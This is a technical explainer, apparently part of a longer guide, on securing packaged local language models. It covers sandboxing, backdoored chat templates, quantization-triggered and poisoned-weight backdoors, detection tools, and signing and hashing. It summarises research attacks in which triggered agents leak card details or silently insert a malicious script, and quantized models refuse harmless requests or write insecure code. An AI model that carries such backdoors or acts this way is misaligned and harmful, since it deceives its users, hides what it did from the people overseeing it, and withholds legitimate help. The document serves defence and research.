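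Tunney published such a launcher, a command named `pledge`, alongside the Linux function. Tunney meant it for programs "downloaded from random strangers on the Internet", and it can also cap the memory and processor time a program uses. If a program can only read files and can't reach the network, Tunney asks, "what could it possibly do?" A language model is unusually well suited to these limits, because it needs only its own file and a way to receive and print text.

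Tunney advises converting an APE file, such as a llamafile, to the native Linux format before putting it under `pledge`. APE files can usually convert themselves, but this means running the file, including any malicious shell commands, without a sandbox. Tunney also offers a separate conversion program, which is safer for a stranger's file. Like llamafile, the `pledge` launcher starts the program even if the kernel lacks the features the sandbox needs, so users have to test for them beforehand.

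Linux developers are still looking for easier ways to sandbox programs. *Landstrip* (Sakkinen, 2026) presents a sandbox based on Landlock for programs such as Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. Sakkinen considers it easier to deploy and less likely to break than a container built with Bubblewrap, an existing Linux tool. This is the developer's own opinion, based on one hand-picked case.

Most people will find it simpler to use one of the more familiar kinds of isolation:

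| Isolation | What a hostile package can still reach | Graphics card | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Folders shared with it, and the network unless the user turns it off | Often needs a card reserved for the virtual machine | Setup, and memory set aside for a second operating system |
| Container | The same, plus the host's kernel | Works on Linux with extra software | Container software, which on macOS and Windows runs a virtual machine anyway |
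| Separate user account | Files that all users can read, and the network | Usually works | Moving files between accounts |
| No network | All the user's files, to read, change or delete | Works | No internet for other programs, if the whole computer is offline |

A virtual machine gives the strongest protection because it has its own kernel. To escape, a malicious program needs a fault in the software that runs the virtual machine, and such faults are rare and valuable. *Security* recommends a virtual machine for llamafiles from untrusted sources. The drawback is mostly speed. The main processor runs a model nearly as fast inside a virtual machine as outside, but without the graphics card a large model may be too slow to use.

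Containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough for a program to escape. Giving a container access to the graphics card adds risk, because the package can then send requests to the graphics driver, a large piece of software with full control of the machine. Some stricter sandboxes don't work with graphics cards at all. For instance, Nvidia's CUDA software creates a file in memory when it starts, and some sandboxes block this because malware can use such files to run programs without saving them to disk.

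llama.cpp's security policy tells people to always run untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. For a bare GGUF file this guards against faults that may or may not exist. For a stranger's package it is the only thing between the stranger's code and the user's files.

Disconnecting from the network is the least disruptive precaution, since a packaged model works offline. But it prevents theft only while the computer is disconnected, and a malicious package can install another program that waits for the connection to return. A separate user account without network access is better, and it is a reasonable compromise for someone who needs the graphics card. However, it depends on file permissions, and on some systems other users can read much of a home folder by default.

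WSL runs Linux in a virtual machine, but in its normal configuration it is not a sandbox. Programs in WSL can open files on the Windows drive and start Windows programs, and an APE file started there may itself run as a Windows program.

A stranger's package has to stay in isolation for as long as the user keeps running it. Running it in a virtual machine for a while and then moving it to the real computer isn't safe, because malware often does nothing harmful when it detects a virtual machine, or waits a few days before doing anything.

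## Changing what the model does without changing the program

Isolation keeps a package away from the user's files, but it doesn't protect the user from harmful answers. Someone who runs a model in a locked-down virtual machine still takes its advice, copies its code and perhaps lets it operate other software, so an attacker who controls the answers can harm the user without escaping from the virtual machine.

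*Behavioural tampering* changes a model so that its answers serve an attacker, without changing the program. No file exploits a parser fault, and the engine runs only its developers' original code, so an antivirus program finds nothing. The change can be in the chat template, in how the weights round during quantization, or in the weights themselves. It is usually a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only under a condition the attacker chose, called the *trigger*.

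### Hidden instructions in the chat template

The chat template $\mathcal{T}$ turns a conversation $m$ into the text the model reads. Fogel and colleagues replaced it with an altered template $\mathcal{T}'$ and left the weights alone. If $\tau$ is a trigger phrase and $\pi$ is a hidden instruction, the altered template works like this:

$$\mathcal{T}'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi, \mathcal{T}(m)) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

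When the phrase appears, the template puts the hidden instruction at the start of the text, before any standing instructions from the person who set up the model. When it doesn't appear, the template produces exactly the same text as the original. The user doesn't see the text in either case, because the interface shows only the messages. The template uses only ordinary features of Jinja2, so the restricted mode that fixed CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python doesn't block it.

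Developers train chat models to give special weight to instructions in that position, so a model that follows the hidden instruction is behaving as trained.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction called for wrong but believable answers. With the altered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. When only one was present, the largest change averaged 1.7 percentage points. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

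In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link of the attacker's choice. Models included the link only when the trigger was present. They did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a web page comment, and 67% when it was encoded.

Better models were mostly easier to manipulate. The smallest Llama model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 19.2%, and the largest model's fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. This is probably because larger models follow instructions more faithfully, although Fogel and colleagues say they haven't established the cause. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

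The attack also works across engines. Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama and two engines common on servers, vLLM and SGLang. llamafile wasn't in the test, but it contains llama.cpp, so the same templates should work there.

An attack can do more harm when the model runs an agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as browsing the web or executing commands. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent episodes on two standard test suites, though with only three models. On the first suite, the triggered attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often covered only the user's task, or the model reached its token limit before acting.

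The test suites include defences against hostile instructions in web pages, emails and other outside material. These had little effect, because the template's instruction doesn't come from such material. One defence did cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Two demonstrations used real agent software. A shopping agent on a mock website sent invented card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and completed the purchase as usual. A programming agent added a line to a web application that loaded a script from the attacker's address, and didn't mention the line in its summary of the work. Both demonstrations had few runs, but neither agent did anything unusual without the trigger.

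### A hidden instruction that is always there

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler altered template. It adds the same hidden instruction to every conversation, telling the model to give a particular label to any sentence that contains a certain word or phrase. The model itself has to check for this trigger.

The researchers tested six open-weight models and three commercial ones on sorting tasks, such as separating spam from legitimate messages. Outsiders can't change the commercial models' templates, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), which has the same effect.

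The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, but the test sets contained equal numbers of each category, so with two categories the attacker's label would be right half the time anyway. On a task with six categories of product reviews, where chance gives 16.7%, the word trigger worked 99.8% of the time with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but had no effect on Mistral-Small, where the rate was 16.6%.

An instruction that is always present can also affect ordinary answers. Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognizing spam fell from 77% to 52% on messages without the trigger. That is close to the score from giving every message the same label, so the model was probably applying the attacker's label to nearly everything, whether or not the trigger was present.

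A user who prints the full text sent to the model will see Wang and colleagues' instruction in the first conversation. With Fogel and colleagues' template, the text looks normal until somebody types the trigger. The template's source code reveals both.

### Reading or replacing the template

Someone other than the model's developer can carry out a template attack by altering the file. Hosting sites don't catch such changes. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners flagged nothing, and then removed the models. The scanners look for malware and unsafe pickle files, but a template is plain text. Wang and colleagues also found that the site's checks missed their templates.

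Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later the company replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, though it might consider the issue in future versions of the site. LM Studio, which makes a popular model runner, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. The software works as designed, but most users have never heard of chat templates, so they are unlikely to review one unless a program shows it to them.

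A user who does know can easily check the template by comparing it line by line, in the GGUF metadata, with the one the model's developer published. If the model is in a llamafile, the user first has to copy the GGUF model out. The comparison makes Fogel and colleagues' change obvious, although it is easy to miss when reading the template alone because it adds fewer than ten lines to what may be hundreds.

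A difference from the official template doesn't prove an attack, because people also change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own standing instructions. Fogel and colleagues think that a site comparing every template with the official one would raise too many false alarms. False alarms matter less to a user with one model, who can read the few lines that differ.

Reviewing every template may also be manageable for a site. Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, or one for every 575 files. A small team could review each distinct template once in a few weeks, then review new ones as they appear.

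Automated review has had mixed results. Fogel and colleagues describe a scanner that would look for templates that check the user's words for a fixed phrase and then add standing instructions. It would have caught the altered models in their tests, but an attacker who expects it can disguise the code. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge their altered templates, and it flagged them in only 15 of 200 checks. The hidden instructions looked much like ordinary sorting tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might well do better.

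The surest defence is to override the template stored in the file with the developer's original. llama.cpp's server can load a template from a separate file, and the stored one then has no effect. Fogel and colleagues used this option to run the altered template in their shopping demonstration.

These checks are reliable only if the engine is genuine. A stranger's package could have a harmless template and an engine that adds the hidden instruction itself.

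### Weights that behave until somebody rounds them

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list, so many different weights end up the same. Suppose the values on the list are 0.1 apart. Every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 then becomes 0.20:

```
0.10      0.15      0.20      0.25      0.30
|         (  A B    |         )         |
```

Suppose a model has only two weights, 0.16 and 0.17, and misbehaves when their sum is above 0.35. At full precision the sum is 0.33, so the model behaves. After quantization both weights are 0.20, so the sum is 0.40 and the model misbehaves.

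In general, if the values are a distance $s$ apart, a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

and any weight within $s/2$ of $\hat{w}$ gives the same result. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models can therefore become identical when quantized even though they behaved differently before.

An attacker can start with a model that misbehaves and retrain it to behave, while keeping each weight within the range that quantization rounds to the same value. The attacker then publishes the well-behaved version, and anyone who quantizes it gets the misbehaving one back.

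The k-quants in GGUF files are harder to attack than the toy example because their scales and offsets depend on all the weights in a subblock. Moving one weight can change how its neighbours round, so nobody can calculate the exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues showed that approximate ranges are enough. They allowed most weights to move only towards their rounded values and froze the ones that matter most for the scales. About 80% of the weights then kept their rounded values, and the bad behaviour came back.

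They tested the attack on three models, with 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and on nine GGUF quantization types. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, for which they prepared one set of weights to work against all nine types at once.

| Scenario | What the figures measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, Q4_K_M | Largest gap in any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Code without a detected security flaw | 71.5% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 88.7 points |
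| Planted advertising | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.0 points |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 30.1 points |

The last column compares the altered model at full precision with its worst quantized version. Each of the three figures comes from a different quantization type. The gaps are smaller but still large for the popular Q4_K_M, at 63.9, 76.2 and 21.8 points. At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a developer choosing by published test scores would have preferred it.

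Egashira and colleagues also made four small chat models that seemed safe at full precision but complied with 75% to 94% of harmful requests when quantized to Q4_K_M. Dardini and colleagues altered translation models so that, once quantized, one of them swapped friend and enemy in up to 85% of test messages translated from English to Ukrainian. They measured no such errors at full precision. The test messages were artificial, and the attack transferred better to some quantization methods than to others.

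Later work has reduced what the attacker needs. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't need to know how the victim will quantize the model and who publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a model they already have. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization attacks to agents.

Here the publisher of the full-precision weights is dishonest. An honest packager can test the model thoroughly before quantizing it and find nothing wrong. Comparing the package with the published weights doesn't reveal the problem either, because the package contains a faithful quantization of them.

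But a package's user is better placed than the packager to notice the bad behaviour. The weights in the package are usually quantized already, and the behaviour needs no trigger phrase, so it shows up in ordinary use. Test scores for the full-precision model don't reveal it. Dardini and colleagues also conclude that people should test the model in the form they will use.

### Defences against quantization attacks

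A packager can add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The attack depends on weights being just inside their ranges, and the noise pushes some of them out. If the noise moves A in the toy example from 0.16 to 0.14, A rounds to 0.10 instead of 0.20. The quantized sum is then 0.30, and the model behaves normally.

In Egashira and colleagues' tests, the right amount of noise restored the original model's security and did little harm to its abilities, but that amount depended on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked well for Qwen2.5-3B but made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably worse, while 0.0001 was enough for the Llama model. The researchers found these levels by trying several on models they knew to be malicious. A packager who doesn't know whether a model is malicious can't tune the noise this way.

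*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared noise with several newer defences. Noise at the higher level and a method called QuantGuard both worked well in most cases against attacks like that of Egashira and colleagues. Almost all the defences failed against a different attack, which plants a few very large weights. These stretch the list of available values so far that many ordinary weights round to zero. If one weight in a group is 10 and the 16 available values are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, they are 0.67 apart, and A and B both round to 0 even with a little noise added.

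| Defence | Success rate of the enormous-weight attack |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% |

ReQOR, Seo and colleagues' method, runs each part of the full-precision model and its quantized counterpart on the same input and measures how much their outputs differ. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result where the differences are largest. A small correction increases memory use by about 3%, while a full correction nearly doubles it, which undoes much of the memory saving from quantization.

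This looks like the best available defence, but Seo and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who knows about it. They tested it on three quantization formats but not on GGUF, although *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* notes that attacks using unusually large weights work on GGUF too. The defence also needs the full-precision model, so packagers can use it but someone who has only the finished package can't.

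### Retrained and poisoned weights

The most direct way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further. A packager can do this before building the package, and so can anyone who publishes an "improved" version of a popular model. Harmful behaviour added this way occurs at any precision, but usually only when the input contains a trigger.

An attacker can also change what a model does when everyone who handles it is honest. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants documents where a developer will collect training data, such as on public websites. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every size, although researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain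 share of the data. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for later training.

Someone who tests a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model trained only on poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German, although the poison was meant to make it do so. The suggested explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the odd behaviour to the task as a whole, while clean examples teach it that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

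An attacker who has a model's weights can add a backdoor by changing very few of them. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, or about 0.0002%, in five and a half minutes. The modified model produced a short marker word when its input contained a trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, its first choice for the next token was the same as before.

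The test used only eight prompts, and a marker word is harmless. Tanveer also warns against assuming such a change would survive conversion to another format. Most packages contain quantized weights, and the rounding might accidentally remove some backdoors, but an attacker who builds the package can easily check whether theirs still works.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

People can't read billions of weights to see what a model will do, so the best check is to compare them with a trusted copy, if there is one. If a packager claims only to have quantized a developer's model, someone else can quantize the original with the same version of llama.cpp and compare the results. The k-quants use no outside data, so the numbers should match if the claim is true. Other types depend on sample text, which the packager would have to publish. A match shows that the packager didn't alter the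 weights, but not that the developer was honest or used clean training data.

Without a trusted copy, the user needs a tool that searches for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft announced one in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on models memorizing some of their training data, including poisoned examples. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized text, picks out fragments that could be triggers, and ranks them by how the model reacts to each. It needs access to the model's files, which any user of an open-weight model has.

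*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested, which had backdoors for writing insecure code. The scanner mainly targets fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoor they had trained themselves, which would be a problem for Microsoft's scanner. Their method takes a public model they assume is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

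One of the researchers' test models reacted to gushing remarks about Harry Potter. For those remarks, the difference was about 200 standard deviations above normal, compared with fewer than four for similar but harmless prompts. A backdoor triggered by a meaningless fixed string was harder to find. On a scale where a perfect ranking of suspicious prompts scores 1, the method scored 0.40 and a random order 0.17. The researchers had also deliberately included prompts close to the triggers. In practice, an investigator would need a collection of prompts large enough to include some close to the trigger by chance, as well as hardware that can train a model.

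Tanveer's scanner shows how hard it is to confirm that a model is clean. It labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so rejecting every suspicious model would mean rejecting all the clean ones.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports on a benchmark for backdoor detection tools that includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could tell that a model was poisoned, but none could reliably determine what the backdoor did.

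More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived safety training and training against bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

### Testing a model by asking it questions

Anyone can test a packaged model by using it, and this works well for detecting a quantization attack. The altered Llama model refused 23.4% of harmless requests at Q4_K_M. At that rate, the chance that 20 harmless requests produce no refusal is $0.766^{20}$, or about 0.5%. Planted advertising would be obvious even sooner. Insecure code is harder to detect because it runs normally, so someone has to look for the flaws.

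Backdoors with a trigger are another matter. If the trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of test prompts, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 tests will miss it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. If the trigger is a sequence of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities, so nobody will find it by chance.

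A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to fragments spread over a conversation, and others that activate only when the victim trains the model further. Testing the model with single questions can't find either kind.

Attackers face a trade-off, though. Fogel and colleagues point out that a useful trigger has to be something the intended victims will type without prompting. A user's own everyday requests are therefore more likely to expose it than a public benchmark. It helps to include questions whose answers the user already knows, since an altered model may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

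Because no test can rule out a backdoor, it makes sense to limit what a wrong answer can do. A model can output a command for an agent to run, but as Tanveer stresses, the command has no effect until other software accepts it. That software can require the user's approval or reject the command. In Fogel and colleagues' shopping demonstration, the browser sent the card details to an address unrelated to the shop. A rule that let the browser contact only the shop's servers would have stopped the theft, whatever was in the template.

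## Checking a package before running it

A user can find out a good deal about a package before starting it. It helps to keep four questions apart, because each needs a different tool:

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged since its author released it? | Cryptographic hash |
| Who released it? | Digital signature |
| What did they make it from? | Provenance record |
| Is it harmless? | Scanning and testing |

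A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, malware can match its published digest and carry a valid signature from its author. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, similarly separates the claims people can sign. In an integrity claim, the signer states that a model has a certain digest. In a provenance claim, they state how they made it and from what. In a property claim, they state a fact about the model itself, such as a test score.

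### Hashes

To calculate a SHA-256 digest, a program starts with a fixed 256-bit number. It reads the file 64 bytes at a time and mixes each block into the number, so the final value depends on every byte. Changing one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the digest, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters.

The check has three steps:

1. The packager calculates the digest and publishes it somewhere other than the download server.
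2. The user downloads the package and calculates its digest.
3. The user compares the two.

Many people compare only the first few characters of a package's digest, which isn't safe. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so about one file in 4.3 billion matches by chance. An attacker can keep changing a few unimportant bytes at the end of a malicious package until those characters match. This takes seconds on a good graphics card, which can compute billions of digests per second. Matching all 64 characters by trial and error would take about $10^{59}$ years at ten billion tries per second.

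The digest covers only the file. A llamafile with the right digest can still run altered code if somebody has put a graphics library in its folder or, on Unix systems, replaced the `ape` loader in the temporary directory.

### Signatures

A signature connects a digest to a person or organization. The signer has a private key, kept secret, and a public key that anyone may have. Their software calculates the file's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The user's software calculates the digest again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The check fails if the file has changed or the signer used a different key.

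Signing solves the problem of the altered mirror, because the mirror's operator can replace the package but can't sign the replacement as Mozilla.ai. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk from distributors is true only for users who check the signature.

The user also has to know whose public key they have. Traditionally, a company called a certificate authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate for the key. The signer then has to protect the private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malware in the signer's name.

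Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore's public log of identities and signatures, which the user's software consults during the check. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) calls this log Rekor. Because the log is public, a company can search it for signatures it didn't make.

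IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to verify the company's Granite models. The user runs a command that includes the signature file, the expected signer (`Granite.Preview@ibm.com`) and the IBM service that confirms the signer's login. Including the expected signer is essential because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own e-mail address.

### Signatures for model files

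A model often consists of many files, and someone who signs only some of them leaves the others open to tampering. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers every file with one signature. A separate signature file contains a list of the digests of all the model's files and a signature over the whole list. The model files stay unchanged. The signer can use Sigstore, a traditional certificate or a bare key.

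The model-signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025), and some large publishers have adopted it. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle, a model-sharing site, as another adopter. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, but still describes the feature as experimental in its instructions.

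*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers are adopting model signing, but people who run models on servers still have to check signatures by hand when they download them. One exception is a Red Hat product with a tool that checks OMS signatures before a model starts.

These signatures seldom help the user of a package, because quantization changes nearly every byte of the weights. IBM's signature on a full-precision model can't match a GGUF file that a volunteer made from it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". CoSAI proposes that whoever quantizes a model first check the developer's signature, then sign the new file with a reference to the original. The resulting chain of signatures shows who handled the model at each step. A user who doubts the quantization step can repeat it and compare the weights.

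A package has the advantage of being a single file, so a signature on it covers the engine, template and weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings. Signing everything and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent the attack.

### Provenance records

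The third-party packager opencoti publishes a record with each of its llamafiles. The record lists the digests of the file and of each graphics library inside it, the exact state of the source code, and every change opencoti made to that code. With such a record, a user can check whether the engine contains the fix for a particular fault, which is hard to learn from llamafile's own release notes.

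The packager writes the record, so it is only as reliable as the packager until somebody checks it. The best check is to rebuild the package from the components it lists and see whether the result is identical. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same bytes. Few users will do this, but anyone who finds a mismatch can warn the others.

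### Code signing and the polyglot file

Windows and macOS have their own signature systems for programs. Electron's *Code Signing*, a guide for developers of desktop applications, warns that users must take several extra steps to run an unsigned program on either system. Linux usually checks signatures when the user installs software through the distribution's package manager, not when a program starts.

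| System | Can it check a signature inside a llamafile? | After conversion to the native format |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Yes, if the file is smaller than 4 GB | The file is already a Windows program |
| macOS | No | Yes, if somebody signs the converted file |
| Linux and BSD | Not normally | Not normally |

Windows uses Authenticode to verify signed programs. The Windows header of a llamafile can point to a signature stored in the file, and that signature covers the shell commands and the weights as well as the Windows code. *Verifying Windows binaries, without Windows* (Trail of Bits, 2020) describes a library for checking Authenticode signatures on other systems, so one signature could in principle serve everyone who downloads the file. However, the signature normally goes at the end of the file, where a ZIP reader starts looking for the directory, so a packager would need to test that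 the llamafile still finds its model.

Microsoft's *Known issues and troubleshooting for SignTool* explains that nobody can sign a Windows program of 4 GB or more because of a design limit from 1996, and that Microsoft has no alternative. Windows can't run files larger than this, but the document also warns that the signing tool may appear to sign them successfully while calculating the wrong digest.

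Windows SmartScreen may warn about a package with a valid signature if the download has little reputation. null program's *My brave new code-signing world* (2026) describes how one independent developer's signing identity builds reputation with each download. A volunteer's first signed package may therefore trigger a warning, but later packages signed with the same identity benefit from the reputation it has built.

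On macOS, the signature is part of Apple's program format. It contains a digest for each 4,096-byte page of the program, and the first page must start with Apple's header. A llamafile starts with "MZ", so it cannot hold an Apple signature. Users may see a message that the developer "cannot be verified".

*Troubleshooting*, in Mozilla.ai's documentation, first suggests allowing the llamafile in the system settings. If that fails, it gives a command that switches off the checks for all programs, runs llamafile, and switches them on again when llamafile closes. This is poor advice for someone who leaves a model running all day, because every other program they download in that time also goes unchecked. If they close the terminal window before the command finishes, the checks may stay off.

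Converting the file to a native format changes its header, so it no longer matches its published digest, and any Windows or OMS signature fails. In Tunney's example, Linux's `file` tool identifies a program as a boot sector before conversion and as an ordinary Linux program afterwards. The user should check the file before converting it and record the new digest afterwards. A packager could also convert, sign and publish a separate Mac version, but would then no longer offer a single download for all systems.

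### Comparing the common parts

All llamafiles built with the same release contain the same program. Palo Alto Networks proposes checking these common parts against known digests or signatures and refusing to run any llamafile in which they differ. This would catch the altered shell commands that retr0reg demonstrated. It could also catch altered graphics source code if the comparison includes the files in the ZIP archive.

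The common parts, which the proposal assumes "should never change between models", do change between releases, so the checker needs a reference copy for each release. The checker would also reject legitimate packages, such as opencoti's llamafiles, which differ from Mozilla.ai's because opencoti changed the source code, and converted llamafiles, which have a different header.

The comparison also misses anything harmful in the parts that are supposed to differ, including the weights, the chat template and a small text file of default options. An altered options file could open the web server to the whole network without changing any code. A user can look for unexpected files by listing the package's contents with the ZIP command in *Creating llamafiles*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation.

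The comparison is most useful to a hosting site or a company that has to screen thousands of llamafiles. An individual with a genuine copy of the program can use that copy to open the stranger's weights instead.

### How scanners work

Most antivirus programs look for byte patterns from known malware and for suspicious features, such as code that unpacks other code. Some also run the file in a virtual machine and watch what it does. Scanners for model files look for constructions specific to each format, such as calls to dangerous Python functions in a pickle.

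Packaged models are hard to scan for malware. A scanner has to read gigabytes of weights to find a few megabytes of code, and the weights look to it like the compressed or encrypted data in which malware often hides. Short byte patterns also turn up by chance. A particular four-byte sequence occurs about once in 4.3 GB of random data, while a particular eight-byte sequence would occur in only about one in four billion files that size.

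Many scanners therefore limit file sizes. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Hugging Face uses, can't scan a file larger than 2 GB, according to its documentation, and its default limit is 100 MB. Unless the operator changes a setting, it skips larger files without a warning. VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus programs, accepts uploads of up to 650 MB. The 351 MB llamafile program is under that limit, but even the small Qwen package is 1.77 GB. Hugging Face avoids the upload limit by sending VirusTotal only a file's digest, but this gives a result only if somebody has already submitted the same file.

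False alarms are common too. In the Hugging Face discussion *llamafile*, users reported that Windows and Bitdefender had blocked a package. A llamafile developer replied that scanners sometimes flag programs with weights inside. The developers couldn't ask Microsoft to clear the package, because its submission form had an upload limit. They could promise only that Microsoft's scanner wouldn't flag the program without weights. *Troubleshooting* tells people whose llamafile stops immediately to check for CrowdStrike, a security product for companies, and ask for an exception. If scanners regularly flag safe packages, users learn to ignore warnings about malicious ones.

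No published test measures how well scanners detect malicious llamafiles. The closest figures concern pickles. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, compared six tools on 80 models that earlier researchers had labelled malicious and 254 harmless ones:

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
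| ModelScan | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | 47.5% | 0.4% |
| PyTorch's restricted reader | 0% | 37.8% |
| Fickling | 0% | 37.8% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 20.5% |
| RE-MOAT | 26.2% | 0% |

The researchers built RE-MOAT, a tool that loads a model, records the program's requests to the operating system, and flags anything outside a short list of normal actions. Of the 21 models it missed, 18 only print a message, and the researchers argue that none of the 21 threatens the computer. If these count as harmless, RE-MOAT had no errors, but the researchers chose that definition.

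RE-MOAT also scanned 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which turned out to be malicious. When malicious files are this rare, even a modest false alarm rate is a problem. If ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the harmless models in that collection, someone would have to check about 4,900 false alarms.

RE-MOAT's approach might suit llamafiles, which mostly do the same few things: read their own file, reserve memory and answer requests. But the researchers don't claim that it would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

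### A genuine signature on a bad model

Suppose Maria, an honest volunteer, tests a new model at full precision and finds that it writes unusually secure code. She then quantizes it to Q4_K_M, builds a llamafile, signs it, and publishes an accurate record of the weights and source code she used. But the model's developer prepared the weights using the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, so the quantized model writes insecure code.

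Alice downloads the llamafile. Its digest matches, the signature is Maria's, the record is true, and her antivirus program finds nothing. All these results are correct, but the model still writes insecure code for Alice. She could have found the problem only by testing the quantized model.

CoSAI suggests that users trust a signer less after a false claim. Maria hasn't made one, because she signed only statements about the file and its ingredients. If she had relied on her full-precision tests to also sign a claim that the package writes secure code, that claim would have been false. A property claim therefore needs to name the digest of the exact file tested. Mozilla.ai warns in *Pre-built llamafiles* that its packages are not endorsements of the models inside.

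The record is still useful after the deception is discovered, because it contains the digest of the original weights. Other people can use that digest to find every package whose record lists those weights, instead of testing each package separately.

### Updates and withdrawal

If Maria deletes her llamafile from Hugging Face, the copies on people's computers remain. The package can't notify Alice, so she has to return to the download page or hear the news elsewhere. For example, Mozilla's notes for version 0.8.4 strongly encouraged anyone with a public llamafile server to upgrade, but only people who read the notes would have known.

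The Eclectic Light Company's *Mach-O* explains that Apple can revoke its approval (called notarization) of a program, and macOS will then block that program. An ordinary llamafile has no such approval to revoke. Antivirus companies can add the digest of a bad package to their lists, but each altered copy has a different digest and won't match the listed one.

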